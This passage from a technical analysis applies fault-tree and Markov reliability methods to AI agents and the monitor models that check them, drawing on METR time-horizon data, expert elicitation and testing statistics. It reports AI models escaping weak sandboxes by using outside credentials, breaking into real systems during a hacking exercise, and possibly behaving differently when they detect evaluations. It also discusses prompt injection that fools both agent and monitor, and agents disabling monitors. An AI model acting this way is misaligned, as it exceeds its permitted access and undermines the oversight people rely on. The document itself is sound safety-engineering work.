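The methods so far assume that every component has a constant failure rate, even if nobody knows its value, but an AI component may not have one. In the monitor example, the component could be an AI agent (a language model that carries out many-step tasks on its own), and the monitor could be a second model that checks the agent's actions. Both fail when they are given a case they handle badly, rather than by wearing out like a tyre, so their failure rates depend on what people ask them to do.

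### A half-life for AI agents

The main evidence for a constant failure rate comes from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do. METR gives agents tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which it succeeds half the time.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant hazard fits METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, which has one more adjustable number. The hazard is the failure rate at a given moment, which may change as a task goes on. If it is constant, an agent with a 50% horizon of h completes a task of length t with probability

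2^(−t/h)

The horizon h is then a half-life, so the failure rate is ln 2/h, or about 0.69/h. Ord suggests that long tasks consist of many small steps, and that failing any one of them fails the whole task.

The formula also predicts that the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about one seventieth of it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data at the time, METR measured horizons of 59 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considers within the margin of error.

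These rates are in failures per hour of human work. If an agent does an hour of human work in six minutes, its failure rate per hour of clock time is ten times as high. A fault tree's deadline is normally in clock time, so the analyst also needs to know how fast the agent works.

### Does the hazard fall, stay constant or rise?

Data in Ord's paper already suggested that a constant hazard does not fit humans. The people METR tested succeeded on about half of the 1.5-hour tasks, so a constant hazard predicts about 0.4% success at 12 hours, but they managed more than 20%. In February 2026, Ord gave up the constant hazard for AI agents too, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A reanalysis of METR's data had fitted Weibull curves, whose shape number k describes how the hazard changes. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls if it is below 1 and rises if it is above 1. Every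 AI model had a k below 1, typically about 0.6, and humans had about 0.37.

The difference matters most for short tasks. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 27 hours. With a constant hazard, it fails 2.5% of one-hour tasks, and its 99% horizon is 23 minutes. With k = 0.6, it fails 9.1% of one-hour tasks, and its 99% horizon is under a minute and a half. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve, but Ord notes that it can give a 99% horizon twenty times as long. Safety analysis needs estimates at these high success rates, and the data do not show which curve is right.

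The hazard may also appear to fall because the data pool easy and hard tasks, even if it is constant within each task. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a constant hazard of 0.1 per hour, and half are hard, with a constant hazard of 1 per hour. The average hazard across the runs still going starts at 0.55 per hour and falls to 0.11 after five hours, because by then nearly all the runs on hard tasks have failed.

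Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a horizon curve cannot show whether the hazard is constant within a task. In the simplest case, METR's curve has the form 1/(1 + t/h), which results if each task has a constant hazard drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 1/h. Hazards that rise within each task can also produce this curve. An analyst could therefore keep constant rates in the Markov chain and sample them. However, the rate varies randomly between tasks and is not a single unknown value, so the analyst should draw a new rate for each task instead of one for the whole mission.

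Running the same task twice gives more information about how the hazard changes during a task. If a one-hour task has a constant hazard λ, two separate runs both succeed with probability e^(−2λ), and so does one run at a two-hour task with the same hazard. With constant hazards, two runs at length t therefore both succeed as often as a single run at length 2t. The single run that matches the pair is longer than 2t if the hazard falls during a task, because two fresh starts are then riskier than one long run, and shorter than 2t if the hazard rises.

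Zhao applied this test to two overlapping releases of METR's data. The matching length was not significantly more than 2t for any model, so there was no evidence of falling hazards. In the older release, it was significantly less than 2t for all five leading models, which points to rising hazards. In the newer release, the result depended on where the human times came from. When Zhao used only tasks on which METR had timed people, none of the ten leading models showed a significant rise in hazard.

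The test assumes that runs of the same task fail independently once we know how hard the task is, and that long tasks are no harder per hour than short ones. To interpret the result as a hazard within a task, we must also assume that a one-hour task is like the first hour of a longer one. METR's data cannot confirm any of these assumptions, and if they are wrong, an apparent rise in the hazard may only mean that difficulty grows faster than human time.

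According to Zhao, another analysis found that all of a model's runs at a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Two copies of the same agent therefore tend to fail on the same tasks, which makes redundancy less effective. With the simple curve above and constant hazards within tasks, both copies fail on a third of tasks at the 50% horizon, compared with a quarter for two independent components.

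### The same task at different lengths

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, varied task length directly, using artificial tasks with a known number of steps. In one task, an agent must follow a hidden chain of nodes, learning the next node only by inspecting the current one. A curve with the same chance of failure at every step fit best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task type.

The exceptions can be large. On the hidden chain, Qwen2.5-72B always succeeded at four steps and succeeded 87% of the time at eight. A constant hazard would then give 76% at sixteen steps, but the model succeeded only 13% of the time, a drop that a test stopping at eight steps would have missed.

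Mittal also reports that the share of correct steps fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, and interprets this as a rising hazard. But the agents rarely recovered from an error, so later steps would be wrong more often even if the hazard of a first error stayed constant.

The study's projections need similar care because they combine an average reliability of 61% per step with a success rate of 42% at eight steps, although 0.61⁸ is only about 2%. The 42% may be an average over separate curves for each model, raised by a few nearly perfect models. If so, putting the average reliability into the formula would understate the success rate at eight steps by a factor of about twenty.

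The nine models were small or are now old, so their failure rates are weak evidence about current agents. Success fell faster with task length when the agent could see only a shortened history of its work, and this finding may stay relevant for longer. The failure rate therefore depends on the agent's set-up as well as on the model.

### New versions

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported 50% horizons of up to 27 hours for public models (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). In March 2025, the longest was about an hour. If the hazards are constant, a 27-hour horizon corresponds to 0.026 failures per human-hour and a one-hour horizon to 0.69. The two rates are not strictly comparable, because METR's tasks became harder between those dates.

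METR now puts the doubling time of the horizon at about 3.6 months. At that pace, the failure rate on a given kind of task falls tenfold in a year. An analyst who uses a year-old estimate for a current model could be off by a factor of ten for this reason alone.

Rates of unwanted behaviour can change just as fast. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports tests in which Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, placed each model in a deliberately weak sandbox (a closed environment meant to contain it). Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%. An update could also raise the rate.

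In a fault tree, a new version of an AI component is a new type of part, so it should have its own failure-rate parameter in the parametric Markov chain. Failure-free hours with the old version are only indirect evidence about the new version's failure rate.

AI components have an advantage in testing because identical copies are easy to make and can run in parallel. Supporting a claim that the failure rate is below 10⁻⁵ per hour takes about 300,000 failure-free hours, which 1,000 copies can complete in under two weeks. For 10⁻⁸ per hour, even 100,000 copies would need four months, and by then the developer may have released another version. Extra copies also can't reveal failures on kinds of task the testers never included.

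### From a test result to a rate

The figures of 39% and 3.1% are shares of scenarios, not hourly rates. If each scenario lasts T hours and the hazard is constant, a share p corresponds to a rate of

−ln(1 − p)/T

For one-hour scenarios, this gives 0.49 per hour for Mythos 5 and 0.031 for Mythos 5.2, and for five-minute scenarios, 5.9 and 0.38 per hour. Mythos 5's rate is about 16 times Mythos 5.2's in both cases, so such tests are better for comparing versions than for estimating either version's rate.

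Running time may not be the right measure. A model can misuse a stray password only if it comes across one. Suppose it comes across them at random, ν times per hour on average, and misuses each one with probability p. The time to the first misuse is then exponentially distributed with rate pν. If a deployed model comes across one password per 1,000 hours on average, the two versions have misuse rates of 3.9 × 10⁻⁴ and 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ per hour.

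The same argument can justify a constant failure rate for an agent even if the hazard changes during each task. If separate short tasks arrive at random, at an average of ν per hour, and each fails independently with probability p, failures occur at rate pν. This requires a stable mix of tasks, and that one failure doesn't make others more likely, as it would if an attacker found a trick that works and repeated it.

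A failure rate estimated from real incidents depends heavily on what the incident count is divided by. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's 2026 search of its records for cases in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during tests. The UK AI Security Institute ran a separate hacking exercise with Claude Mythos 5 and deliberately gave it internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers the runs in which the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations.

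| What the count covers | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Runs of the UK exercise | 9 of 43 | 21% |
| Cybersecurity test records with suspected internet access | 3 of about 141,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Records that a first scan flagged for closer review | 4 of 9.2 million | 4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| All records in the wider search | 4 of about 481 million | 8 × 10⁻⁹ |

The highest share is about 25 million times the lowest. Small samples explain little of this difference, since 9 out of 43 is consistent with a true share of roughly 11% to 35%. In most of the 481 million records, the model probably had no chance to reach an outside system, while in the UK exercise it had one every time. The rows also cover different models and tests. For a fault tree, we need the share among situations like those the deployed system will meet, and none of these rows provides it.

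Failing a task is also not the same as causing harm. In METR's tests, an agent fails if it doesn't complete the task. In practice, the result would often be a program that doesn't work, which someone notices and fixes. An agent can complete its task and still do harm on the way, so the rate of harm could be higher than the task failure rate.

Test conditions also differ from deployment. Anthropic's models ran these cybersecurity tests without the safeguards that the company adds to its released models, which would make the measured rates too high for normal use. Real users may also create situations that no tester thought of, which would make the measured rates too low.

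An analyst might therefore multiply four uncertain numbers: the tasks per hour, the chance of failure per task, the share of failures that do harm, and a correction for the difference between test and deployment. If the four are independent and lognormal, the resulting rate has an error factor of 9 when each has an error factor of 3, and 100 when each has an error factor of 10.

### Asking experts

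Current AI risk models rely on expert estimates where tests leave gaps. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out a procedure for using such estimates and applies it to criminals who use AI in cyberattacks. The model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker per year, the chance of success and the damage per successful attack. The chance of success is the product of the chances for each step of the attack.

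They link each factor to a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks. For each of about five tasks of increasing difficulty, they ask experts what the factor would be if that task were the hardest an AI model could solve. The experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two values. After a discussion, the experts answer again. A program fits a distribution to each answer and samples from these distributions.

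In each round of sampling, the program picks one expert at random and draws every factor from that expert's answers, which keeps a pessimist's high estimates together. Suppose an attack has five steps, and one expert gives each step a 10% chance of success while another gives each 1%. Drawing all five from one expert at a time makes the attack's average chance of success 5 × 10⁻⁶. Choosing an expert separately for each step makes it 5 × 10⁻⁷, a tenth as much. Components that share an unknown failure rate have a similar effect.

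Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) approached 43 cybersecurity experts for *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, and nine took part. Each expert had to give 50 estimates, twice, for a single scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms. The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. One gave an estimate that was a third of the value without AI, apparently because they had overlooked that value.

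To cover more scenarios, the researchers also had a language model simulate five experts. Its probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but some of its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times the simulated one. The researchers advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers.

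There is some evidence that experts notice false probabilities. The researchers falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, and the reviewer objected to all three. But these probabilities were for the case without AI, which has a historical record, so the experiment is little evidence that experts would notice bad estimates for future models.

This procedure would need some changes to work for a dynamic fault tree. It estimates risks per year from people who misuse AI, not the failure rate of an AI component. Murray and colleagues decided against Markov models, partly because the models' parameters are "rarely observed". They chose Bayesian networks, which represent how events depend on each other but, in the version they use, not how the system changes over time. To get a failure rate, an analyst would have to ask the experts about time explicitly, for example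 how many failures they expect in 1,000 hours of a specified kind of work.

### Hardware rates in a self-driving car

The vehicle guidance study by Ghadhab and colleagues shows what a dynamic fault tree with an AI component might look like. Their cars have to perceive the surroundings, plan a path and control the brakes and other actuators. The failure rates are illustrative:

| Part | Failures per hour |
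|---|---|
| Sensors, actuators and control units | 10⁻⁷ |
| Driver-assistance computer, permanent faults | 10⁻⁵ |
| Driver-assistance computer, temporary faults | 10⁻⁴ |
| Safety mechanism that detects faults | 10⁻⁵ |

The study assumes that the perception and planning functions have no internal faults and fail only when their hardware fails or they receive faulty input. A self-driving car would typically use AI for perception, so the study sets the failure rate that is hardest to estimate to zero. This was reasonable for comparing hardware layouts, but the results don't cover cases where the perception system overlooks a pedestrian while all the hardware works.

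Even a low failure rate could change the result considerably. In the design with a main path and a fallback path, the system has a 1.0% probability of failing within 10,000 hours. Adding a perception fault that no backup covers, with a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, roughly doubles that probability to 2.0%. METR's 0.026 failures per human-hour is 26,000 times that rate, but software tasks and road perception are too different to use either figure as an estimate of the other.

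Another design in the study has three parallel paths and a voter that overrules any single path that is wrong. If all three run the same perception software, they may misread the same scene in the same way, and the voter would accept the error. To model this, the fault tree would need one internal fault that disables all three paths.

The study's method can include such a fault, because the standard tree for each function has an optional event for internal faults. Ghadhab and colleagues have published the trees for all eight of their scenarios, so an analyst could add the event to one of them and enter its rate as a variable, as the study already does for the hardware.

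## What can be concluded when AI rates are known only to a factor of ten?

Nobody seems to have published a parametric fault tree with failure rates for AI components, at least among the preprints where such work usually appears first. A lack of software doesn't explain this, since Ghadhab and colleagues already used symbolic rates for the hardware of their self-driving cars.

Two related approaches do include AI failures. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) calculates a self-driving car's failure rate from two types of perception error. It multiplies the rate of each error by the probability of a traffic situation in which that error is dangerous, then adds the products. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) fits a Markov chain to recorded runs of AI agents, with task success and fatal failure as the two end states. That chain measures time in steps rather than hours, and fitting it requires recordings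 of the agent at work. For an agent with few recorded failures, we can still use the monitor example to see what we would learn from a fault tree.

### A range too wide for a certificate

The component is again an AI agent, and the monitor is a second model that checks it. The agent works on a company's servers and attempts something harmful at rate α. The monitor halts the agent before the action takes effect, unless the monitor has already broken down, which happens at rate μ. Suppose the best guesses are α = 10⁻³ and μ = 10⁻⁴ per hour, the job takes 100 hours, and the unreliability must not exceed 10⁻³. Both rates are illustrative, not measured, and each could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

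With the best-guess rates, αμt²/2 is 5 × 10⁻⁴ and the exact formula gives 4.7 × 10⁻⁴, about half the limit. The unreliability rises with both rates throughout the range, so it is lowest (5 × 10⁻⁶) when both are ten times lower than the guesses and highest (2.6 × 10⁻²) when both are ten times higher. It would start to fall only if α exceeded about 1.8 × 10⁻² per hour, just above the range.

That range spans a factor of about 5,000, and the limit is well inside it. Treating the rates as independent lognormal variables with an error factor of 10 narrows the range, but the unreliability still has about a one in three chance of exceeding the limit. Nobody could responsibly certify the system on this evidence. The analyst also can't ignore either rate, because both elasticities are close to 1 at the best-guess rates.

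### Working backwards from the limit

Early in a design, as Jansen and colleagues note, engineers deliberately leave failure rates open and ask which values would make the system reliable enough. The limit of 10⁻³ then becomes a requirement for the monitor. For small μ, the unreliability is close to

μ × [1/α − e^(−αt)(t + 1/α)]

At the worst α in the range, 10⁻² per hour, the bracketed term is 26.4 hours, so μ can be at most about 3.8 × 10⁻⁵ per hour.

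Supporting such a rate with 95% confidence would take about 80,000 failure-free hours of testing. This follows from the rule of three: T failure-free hours support a rate below 3/T, because the probability of no failures, e^(−μT), falls to 5% when μT reaches about 3. For the monitor, 3/(3.8 × 10⁻⁵) is about 80,000. For 99% confidence the multiple is 4.6, which gives about 120,000 hours. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, gives the same two multiples for software that runs continuously. If the monitor fails once during the test, the multiple for 95% confidence rises to 4.7, and the test needs about 125,000 hours in total.

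A team could instead test the whole system without using the tree. To support a failure probability below 10⁻³ per job, it would need to run 3,000 jobs, or 300,000 hours, without damage. Using the tree reduces the testing to about a quarter of that, but people must then trust the tree to accept the result.

The requirement is also 2.6 times stricter than the best guess for the monitor's failure rate, which is a sign of trouble before testing begins. If the best guess is right, the monitor has about a 1 in 3,000 chance of running for 80,000 hours without failing. Even at the lowest rate in the range, 10⁻⁵ per hour, it would pass less than half the time. A developer who does this calculation first will want to change the design or learn more about the agent before paying for the test.

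The answer barely depends on the upper limit for α. The bracket in the formula never exceeds 29.8 hours for any α, because an agent that misbehaves very often gets caught while the monitor still works. A monitor with a rate of at most 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour therefore meets the limit for every constant α, and supporting that rate takes about 90,000 hours of testing instead of 80,000. If the agent's hazard changes during the job, we can use a cruder bound. Damage requires the monitor to fail within the 100 hours, which has a probability of at most μt. A monitor rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour is then low enough whatever the agent does, provided it can't disable the monitor. Supporting that rate takes 300,000 hours, as many as testing the whole system.

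### What a failure-free hour has to contain

The rule of three is simple to derive, but its conditions are hard to meet. According to Ladkin, the inputs during the test must have the same distribution as those in later use, the chance of failure must stay constant, and the testers must notice every failure. One of his examples is a program whose developer insisted that it did not depend on satellite navigation signals. When the assessors switched on a jammer, the program soon stopped working properly, a problem that no amount of testing without a jammer would have revealed.

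The monitor is also hard to test, because one that has stopped working looks the same as a working one except when the AI attempts something harmful. At the best guess for α, 80,000 hours of ordinary work would include only about 80 such attempts. Running 800 copies for 100 hours each would finish the test in about four days, but it would not add any harmful attempts.

Testers would therefore have to plant harmful actions and see whether the monitor catches them. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, judges the strength of a clean result by how much more likely a good system is to produce it than a bad one. Suppose we want to know whether a model gives harmful answers to one prompt in 1,000 or one in 2,000. A clean result on 520 prompts multiplies the odds of the higher rate by only 0.77. Passing a single test that bad systems fail 90% of the time and good ones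 10% of the time is as strong evidence as a clean result on roughly 4,400 prompts. Kaur also warns that models can behave differently when they detect an evaluation, so planted actions need to look like real ones.

### Restoring the monitor every two hours

Instead of proving that the monitor rarely breaks down, the developer can limit how long a breakdown lasts. Suppose that every δ hours someone shows the monitor a known harmful action and restarts it from a clean copy if it doesn't respond. Damage then requires the monitor to break down and the agent to misbehave within the same interval, which has a probability of about αμδ²/2. There are t/δ intervals, so the total is about

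αμtδ/2

For δ = 2 hours, this is one fiftieth of the original αμt²/2. With both rates at their highest, it is 10⁻³, which equals the limit. The exact figure is 9.9 × 10⁻⁴ if someone restarts the agent after each halt so that it works for the full 100 hours, and 6.3 × 10⁻⁴ if the agent stays off after its first halt. Without checks, the corresponding figures are 3.6% and 2.6%.

The system now meets its limit throughout the range, without further testing of either rate. The developer has to verify a schedule instead of an uncertain rate, which is much easier. However, this depends on the checks working. If they miss 10% of the monitor's breakdowns, those breakdowns last until the end of the job and raise the worst-case risk to 3.2 × 10⁻³, even if the agent stays off after a halt. Restarting can help a monitor that has crashed or been misled by something in its recent input, but a monitor that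 never recognised a certain kind of attack will still miss it after the restart.

Regular restarts also make the test results easier to interpret. Ladkin discusses software that returns to its initial state at set times. All the inputs between two restarts then count as one trial, which succeeds or fails independently of the others. We no longer need a constant hazard within the two hours, only a stable probability of failure per session. This requires a complete restart. Ladkin says that part of the Linux kernel's working memory keeps its contents through a restart because the random-number generator uses them as a starting point. An AI monitor that keeps notes between sessions would violate the condition much more seriously.

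### Comparisons that survive the uncertainty

A designer choosing between two systems may not need either system's absolute risk. If the same unknown rates affect both in the same way, they largely cancel when we divide one risk by the other. The following figures assume that the agent stays off after its first halt:

| Unreliability over 100 hours | Both rates ten times lower | Best guesses | Both rates ten times higher |
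|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor, no checks | 5.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.6 × 10⁻² |
| One monitor, checked every ten hours | 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.1 × 10⁻³ |
| One monitor, checked every two hours | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Two independent monitors, no checks | 3.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.5 × 10⁻³ |

Each row spans a factor of several thousand or more, yet checking every two hours instead of every ten always cuts the risk by a factor of 4.9 to 5.0. A manager could decide whether the extra checks are worth their cost without knowing either rate to within a factor of ten.

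A second monitor is better than two-hourly checks at the best-guess rates but worse when both rates are high, because its benefit depends on μ. Two monitors also rarely fail independently, and if at least 3% of breakdowns disable both at once, two-hourly checks are better everywhere in the range. The choice therefore depends less on the rates than on how much the two monitors have in common, so a designer should look into that first.

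### Is the exercise worth the trouble?

Some experts doubt that detailed risk models make sense with so little data. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts on AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. The workshop dealt with risks to society, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks, rather than component failures, but data were scarce there too. The disasters that these AI models describe have not happened, so the models cannot be compared with past events as flood models can.

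Jackson and colleagues suggest sensitivity analysis as a partial check when there are no outcomes to compare a model against. If a result hardly changes when an input changes a great deal, an error in that input matters less. If the ranking of the inputs by importance stays the same when different experts supply the numbers, the model is at least coherent. Neither property shows that the model is right. The monitor example passes only part of this check. Throughout the range, μ matters at least about as much as α, and at the worst corner it matters more than twice as much, but the result is highly sensitive to both.

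Jackson and colleagues also argue that agreement on rankings may be more useful than accurate totals. Two models could give very different estimates of annual damage and still rank the same countermeasure first. In the table, the ranking of the check intervals stays the same when the totals change, but the ranking of the second monitor does not, so an analyst has to test whether a ranking is stable before relying on it.

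The workshop's participants warned that where data are sparse, a more detailed model can give a false sense of accuracy and be very sensitive to poorly founded assumptions. Adding parameters also adds possible correlations, since five parameters form ten pairs and ten parameters form 45. Most current models assume independence, which Jackson and colleagues consider rarely justified.

This is a good argument against a tree with forty guessed AI rates, but a weaker one against keeping the rates as symbols, because a formula can show which data are worth collecting before anyone collects them. Jackson and colleagues themselves say that building a model is useful before anyone puts numbers in, partly because it exposes gaps in the evidence.

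In the monitor example, testing the agent first can shorten the total test time, because the agent's rate is higher and so takes less time to measure. Testing only the monitor takes 80,000 hours if the agent's rate α is assumed to be at its upper limit of 10⁻² per hour. Suppose the developer first runs the agent for 10,000 hours in a closed environment and counts ten harmful attempts, as the best guess predicts. The 95% upper limit for α falls to 1.7 × 10⁻³ per hour. The highest acceptable μ then rises from 3.8 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, and supporting it takes 23,000 failure-free hours of monitor testing. The total falls to 33,000 hours, but the two limits hold together with 90% confidence instead of 95%.

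For the first time, the required rate is also above the best guess for the monitor. A monitor exactly as good as the guess would still have only a one in ten chance of running for 23,000 hours without a breakdown, so a longer test that allows a few breakdowns would suit it better. None of this requires precise knowledge of the rates, but the tree must be small enough that somebody could test each of its leaves.

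### One cause, two failures

So far, the agent and the monitor have failed for separate reasons. Suppose instead that a malicious web page can make the agent do something harmful and also persuade the monitor that the action is fine. If this happens at rate β, it adds about βt to the unreliability. At β = 10⁻⁵ per hour, one hundredth of the best guess for α, the addition is 10⁻³, which alone reaches the limit. Checking the monitor every two hours doesn't help, because it works normally until the attack. Supporting a β below 10⁻⁵ per hour takes 300,000 hours of testing the two together, so the tree no longer reduces the testing needed.

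We can't infer β from α and μ, however well we estimate them. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* shows how large an error assuming independence can cause. Suppose two programs each fail with probability 10⁻⁵ in any given hour. If they fail independently, both fail in the same hour with probability 10⁻¹⁰. If the actual probability is 10⁻⁷, a hundred years of testing would probably show no joint failures, and an analyst who took this as proof of independence would understate the risk a thousandfold. The paper also describes an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict.

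Those programs were at least written by different people, whereas an agent and its monitor may be copies of the same model. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites experiments in which agents built on the same model tended strongly to fail together, and concludes that analysts should not multiply component reliabilities without evidence that the components fail independently. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) calls it a key challenge to design systems in which the monitor fails independently of the agent. One option is a monitor that follows fixed rules, which offers formal guarantees but covers few new kinds of failure.

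A fixed rule can also remove a path from the tree. If the server refuses every request from the agent to delete a database, no one has to estimate how often the agent will try. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, looked at five fields, including nuclear power and aviation, and found that all combine firm guarantees against unacceptable events with probability estimates for the rest. They doubt that today's AI models can supply such guarantees themselves, because developers train them instead of designing each part. The guarantee would have to come from ordinary software around the model, such as the server's permissions.

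### When the tree is wrong

In the priority-AND gate, a working monitor is assumed to catch everything. That may be reasonable for a pressure switch, but an AI monitor will miss some harmful actions even when it is working. If it misses a share c of them, the unreliability rises by about c × (1 − e^(−αt)). With c = 1%, this adds 9.5 × 10⁻⁴ at the best guess for α and 6.3 × 10⁻³ at the highest. The same formula applies if c is the share of jobs in which somebody forgets to switch the monitor on. At the highest α, forgetting in about one job in 600 is enough to reach the limit.

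For many AI monitors, c is probably more important than μ, so a tree without c omits the more important parameter, however precise its result. Adding c is easy, since a parametric chain can contain unknown probabilities as well as unknown rates. It also leads to a different test, which uses planted attacks. To meet the limit at the highest α, c has to be below 0.16%, even if the monitor never breaks down. By the rule of three, showing this takes about 1,900 planted attacks without a miss. This is far less work than waiting 80,000 hours, but it only works if the planted attacks resemble real ones.

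Other failures are missing from the tree because nobody has thought of them. Pan and colleagues describe an assistant for maintenance technicians that retrieves an outdated procedure. A language model presents the procedure as current, and the technician follows it and makes the wrong repair, though no single component appears to have failed. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published in July 2026, OpenAI reported that limited internal use of a long-running model had revealed new kinds of failure that its tests before deployment had missed. The company paused access, wrote new tests based on these failures, and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access. A fault tree drawn before that trial would have lacked those branches. Jackson and colleagues warn that an estimate covering only some of the possible scenarios may be a lower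 bound, whereas certifying safety requires an upper bound.

We can estimate how much is missing. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) bounds the probability that the next session will show a kind of failure not seen in any earlier session. Ecologists face the same problem when they estimate the chance that the next animal they catch will belong to a species they have not caught before.

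In this method, an imaginary gambler bets repeatedly that the chance of a new kind of failure is below some value u. The gambler gains a little money after each session without a new kind of failure and loses money after each session with one. As long as the true chance is above u, the odds don't favour the gambler, so reaching twenty times the original stake is strong evidence that the chance has fallen below u. This bound on the chance stays valid however often the developer checks it, so testing can stop as soon as it is low enough.

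Li and colleagues tried this on about 5,000 recorded sessions of coding agents, whose failures they had sorted into 538 kinds. They needed 3,045 sessions on average to bring the bound on the chance of a new kind of failure below 10%. That is still far too high for the monitor example, because a job of fifty two-hour sessions, each with a 10% chance of a new kind of failure, would almost certainly include at least one. Most would presumably be harmless bugs, but the bound includes them along with the dangerous ones unless the testers count only dangerous failures. The test sessions must also resemble later use, or differ from it in a way that the testers know exactly.

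### Rates that do not stay still

Every calculation with α and μ assumes that both rates are constant throughout the mission. As the previous section described, the evidence on whether agents' hazards stay constant within a task is mixed. Butler and Finelli point out that a changing rate requires more testing, because testers have to estimate it separately for each stage of the mission. If the monitor is more likely to break down after 90 hours than after ten, 80,000 hours of testing in ten-hour runs would not measure the later, higher rate.

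Rates can also vary from one period to the next. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 occasions on which self-driving test cars in California left autonomous mode between December 2017 and November 2019. If the rate per mile were constant apart from a steady trend, the monthly counts should vary about as much as random arrivals do. The variance was twice as large as that for Waymo and three times as large for Pony AI. Once they allowed for this extra variance, Waymo's apparent improvement over the two years was no longer distinguishable from zero. Failures that cluster also weaken the rule of three, because they make a long period without failures more likely even if the average rate is high.

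Each new version of the monitor also needs its own test. A developer who updates it every month and wants 80,000 failure-free hours within each version's first week would need to run about 480 copies day and night.
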